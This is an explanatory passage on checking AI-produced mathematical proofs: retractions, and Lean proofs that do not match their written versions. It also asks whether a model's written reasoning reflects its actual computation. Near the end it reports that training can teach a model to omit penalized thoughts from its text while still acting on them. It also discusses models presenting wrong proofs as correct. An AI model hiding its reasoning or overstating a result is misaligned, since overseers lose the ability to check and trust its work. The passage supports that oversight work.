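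OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A reviewer who checked only the new steps in the two dependent manuscripts could have approved all of those steps, as in Ought's multiplication example. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

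These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but 2% is not an estimate of the error rate, because experts had read few of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean.

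Some experts couldn't follow the text well enough to judge it. A mathematician who wrote about the release said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. If the model claimed solutions to some of them, those claims would help measure how often it presents a wrong proof as correct.

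A Lean check covers only the code, so the accompanying written proof could still be wrong even if the code passes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, with both a written proof and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. For example, an estimate in Lemma 8.6 is stronger in the text than in the Lean code that the text cites for it.

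Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. It also describes a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. OpenAI has not released this proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before it is released.

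Formal checking is becoming more common. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* describes an earlier release in which every result had a Lean certificate. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI said that finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. But a formal proof has to start from a precise statement. The claim "This network will serve the city well" has no precise formulation, so a planner can't replace the judge of a transit design with Lean.

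### Do the words carry the computation?

Even if a reviewer approves every sentence, the network may have reached its answer in another way. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps don't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. In the solution about Tyrion's masks, for example, the phrase "2 days in a day", taken literally, gives no reason to multiply by two, but the model did so anyway, presumably because the question was about two days.

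There are good reasons to think the words often matter. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes the next word. For a longer chain, it has to write something down and read it again. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned in writing could keep a running total for far longer than those that answered directly. Wrong steps can also mislead a model that reads them, as happened to the teacher model that had to continue a student's faulty solutions. It still recovered in some cases, so it didn't always rely on the text.

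Other experiments show that the meaning of the words can be irrelevant. Some transformers found more paths through mazes after training on search traces from the wrong maze. Written working can also help during training without being needed afterwards. The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues analysed learned from written working that they gradually deleted, and it could eventually multiply without writing any.

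A standard transformer can recompute all its activations from its weights and the text so far, so the text is a complete record of its state, which seems to be what Christiano asked for. But the record is complete only for that particular network, which may respond to wording, length or position in ways a human reader wouldn't notice. For example, the network may not use the sentence "the carry is 1" as a carry, even though human readers would agree on what it means.

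Process supervision rewards written steps that look right to a reviewer. This can make the steps more accurate without making the model's answer depend on them. If the reviewer penalizes certain thoughts, training can also teach the model to leave them out of the text while still acting on them.

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on a step it has written by changing the step and letting the model continue. For example, if the model has written 5x = 6x − 14, the experimenter can replace this with 5x = 6x − 7. A model that relies on the equation should now answer 7 or point out the mistake. If it writes 14 without comment, it got the answer from somewhere else, perhaps from the original question. The experimenter doesn't need the right answer to the original problem, but does need to know what should follow from the altered step, which is easy to work out for an equation and much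 harder for a forecast of passenger numbers.
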